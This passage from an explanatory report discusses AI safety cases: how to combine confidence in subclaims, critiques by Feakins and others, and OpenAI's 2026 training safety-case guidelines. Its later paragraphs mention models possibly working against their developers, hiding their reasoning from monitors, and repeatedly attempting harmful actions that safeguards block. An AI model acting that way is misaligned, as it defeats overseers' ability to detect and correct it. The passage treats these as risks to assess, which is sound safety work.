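They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims that depend on judgements about the future, such as how skilled attackers will become. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 20 of them at 99.3% each, the product falls to 87%. A developer could raise the figure by leaving doubts out, so an auditor shouldn't treat a high number as a sign of a thorough case.

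The two methods give similar answers when the doubts are small, but the product is correct only if the claims are independent, while the sum of doubts gives a minimum that holds however the claims are related. Suppose the auditor is 99% sure of each of three of the payments agent's subclaims but only 70% sure that employees rarely confirm a thief's account. The product gives 68% confidence that all four are true, and the sum of doubts gives a minimum of 67%. That confidence couldn't exceed 70% even if the auditor were certain of the other three subclaims.

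These figures apply when every subclaim has to be true. Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence instead, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. If two arguments each give 80% confidence and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. The second argument may add nothing if both depend on the same assumption, as two tests of the monitor that use the same forgeries probably do.

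The starting probabilities are usually somebody's opinion. To make them easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate them. Another auditor can repeat that procedure, but a repeatable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, and the models may share blind spots. The overall percentage therefore deserves less trust than its precision suggests. It is best used to compare subclaims and decide which one to investigate next.

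In aviation and car-making, published standards set how much evidence each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

### Safety cases at AI companies

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace most of the later work to two papers from that year, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The UK's AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

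Researchers have developed several kinds of argument for safety. For the payments agent, an *inability* argument would be that it only drafts payments and cannot send money. A *control* argument would be that it can send money, but the bank's check stops harmful payments. A *trustworthiness* argument would be that it could pay a thief but can be relied on not to. The last is the hardest to support because it depends on how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

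Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the method without enough of its substance. In the cases they reviewed, the argument usually begins when the model is finished, and concludes that it is safe to release because testers couldn't find a serious problem. The safety of aircraft engines depends on careful decisions throughout their design as well as on final tests. They also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because dividing the argument by stage makes it harder to see how decisions at one stage affect another. They criticise a published template for supporting a claim directly with evidence and leaving out the argument that connects them.

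Some AI safety researchers are more sceptical of safety cases. Greenblatt, for example, worries that writing one encourages developers to argue for a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where a document exists to approve a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should record the search for hazards from the start of development. That is a good answer if the developer really begins with the hazards, but an outsider who sees only the finished document can't easily tell whether they did.

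OpenAI published its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The proposal calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

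The guidelines cover the model's training, its containment and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, reports that someone from another team would write a dissenting report on each case and estimate the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the argument, OpenAI would pause every run that relied on it.

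This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, because the argument now has to exist during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers. A company that buys a payments agent would still need a separate safety case for its own tools, permissions and staff.

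By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection whose importance changes over a model's life. During training, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. When more people get access, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the product. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections together are sufficient, and internal safety bodies may review that judgement.

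Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will examine part of the argument at OpenAI. Mowshowitz lists the four claims it will assess: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests don't produce such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. These claims depend heavily on one another. If models can hide their reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that they made none. One hidden flaw could make three of the four claims look well supported, so assessors shouldn't multiply their confidence in each claim as if the claims were independent.

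Critics also doubt that a list of risks can ever be complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a great improvement if the company fully carries them out, but worries that they rely on listing risks. He doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would make safety cases less misleading, because a safeguard that blocks 50 attempts is evidence both that the safeguard works and that the model keeps attempting harmful behaviour.
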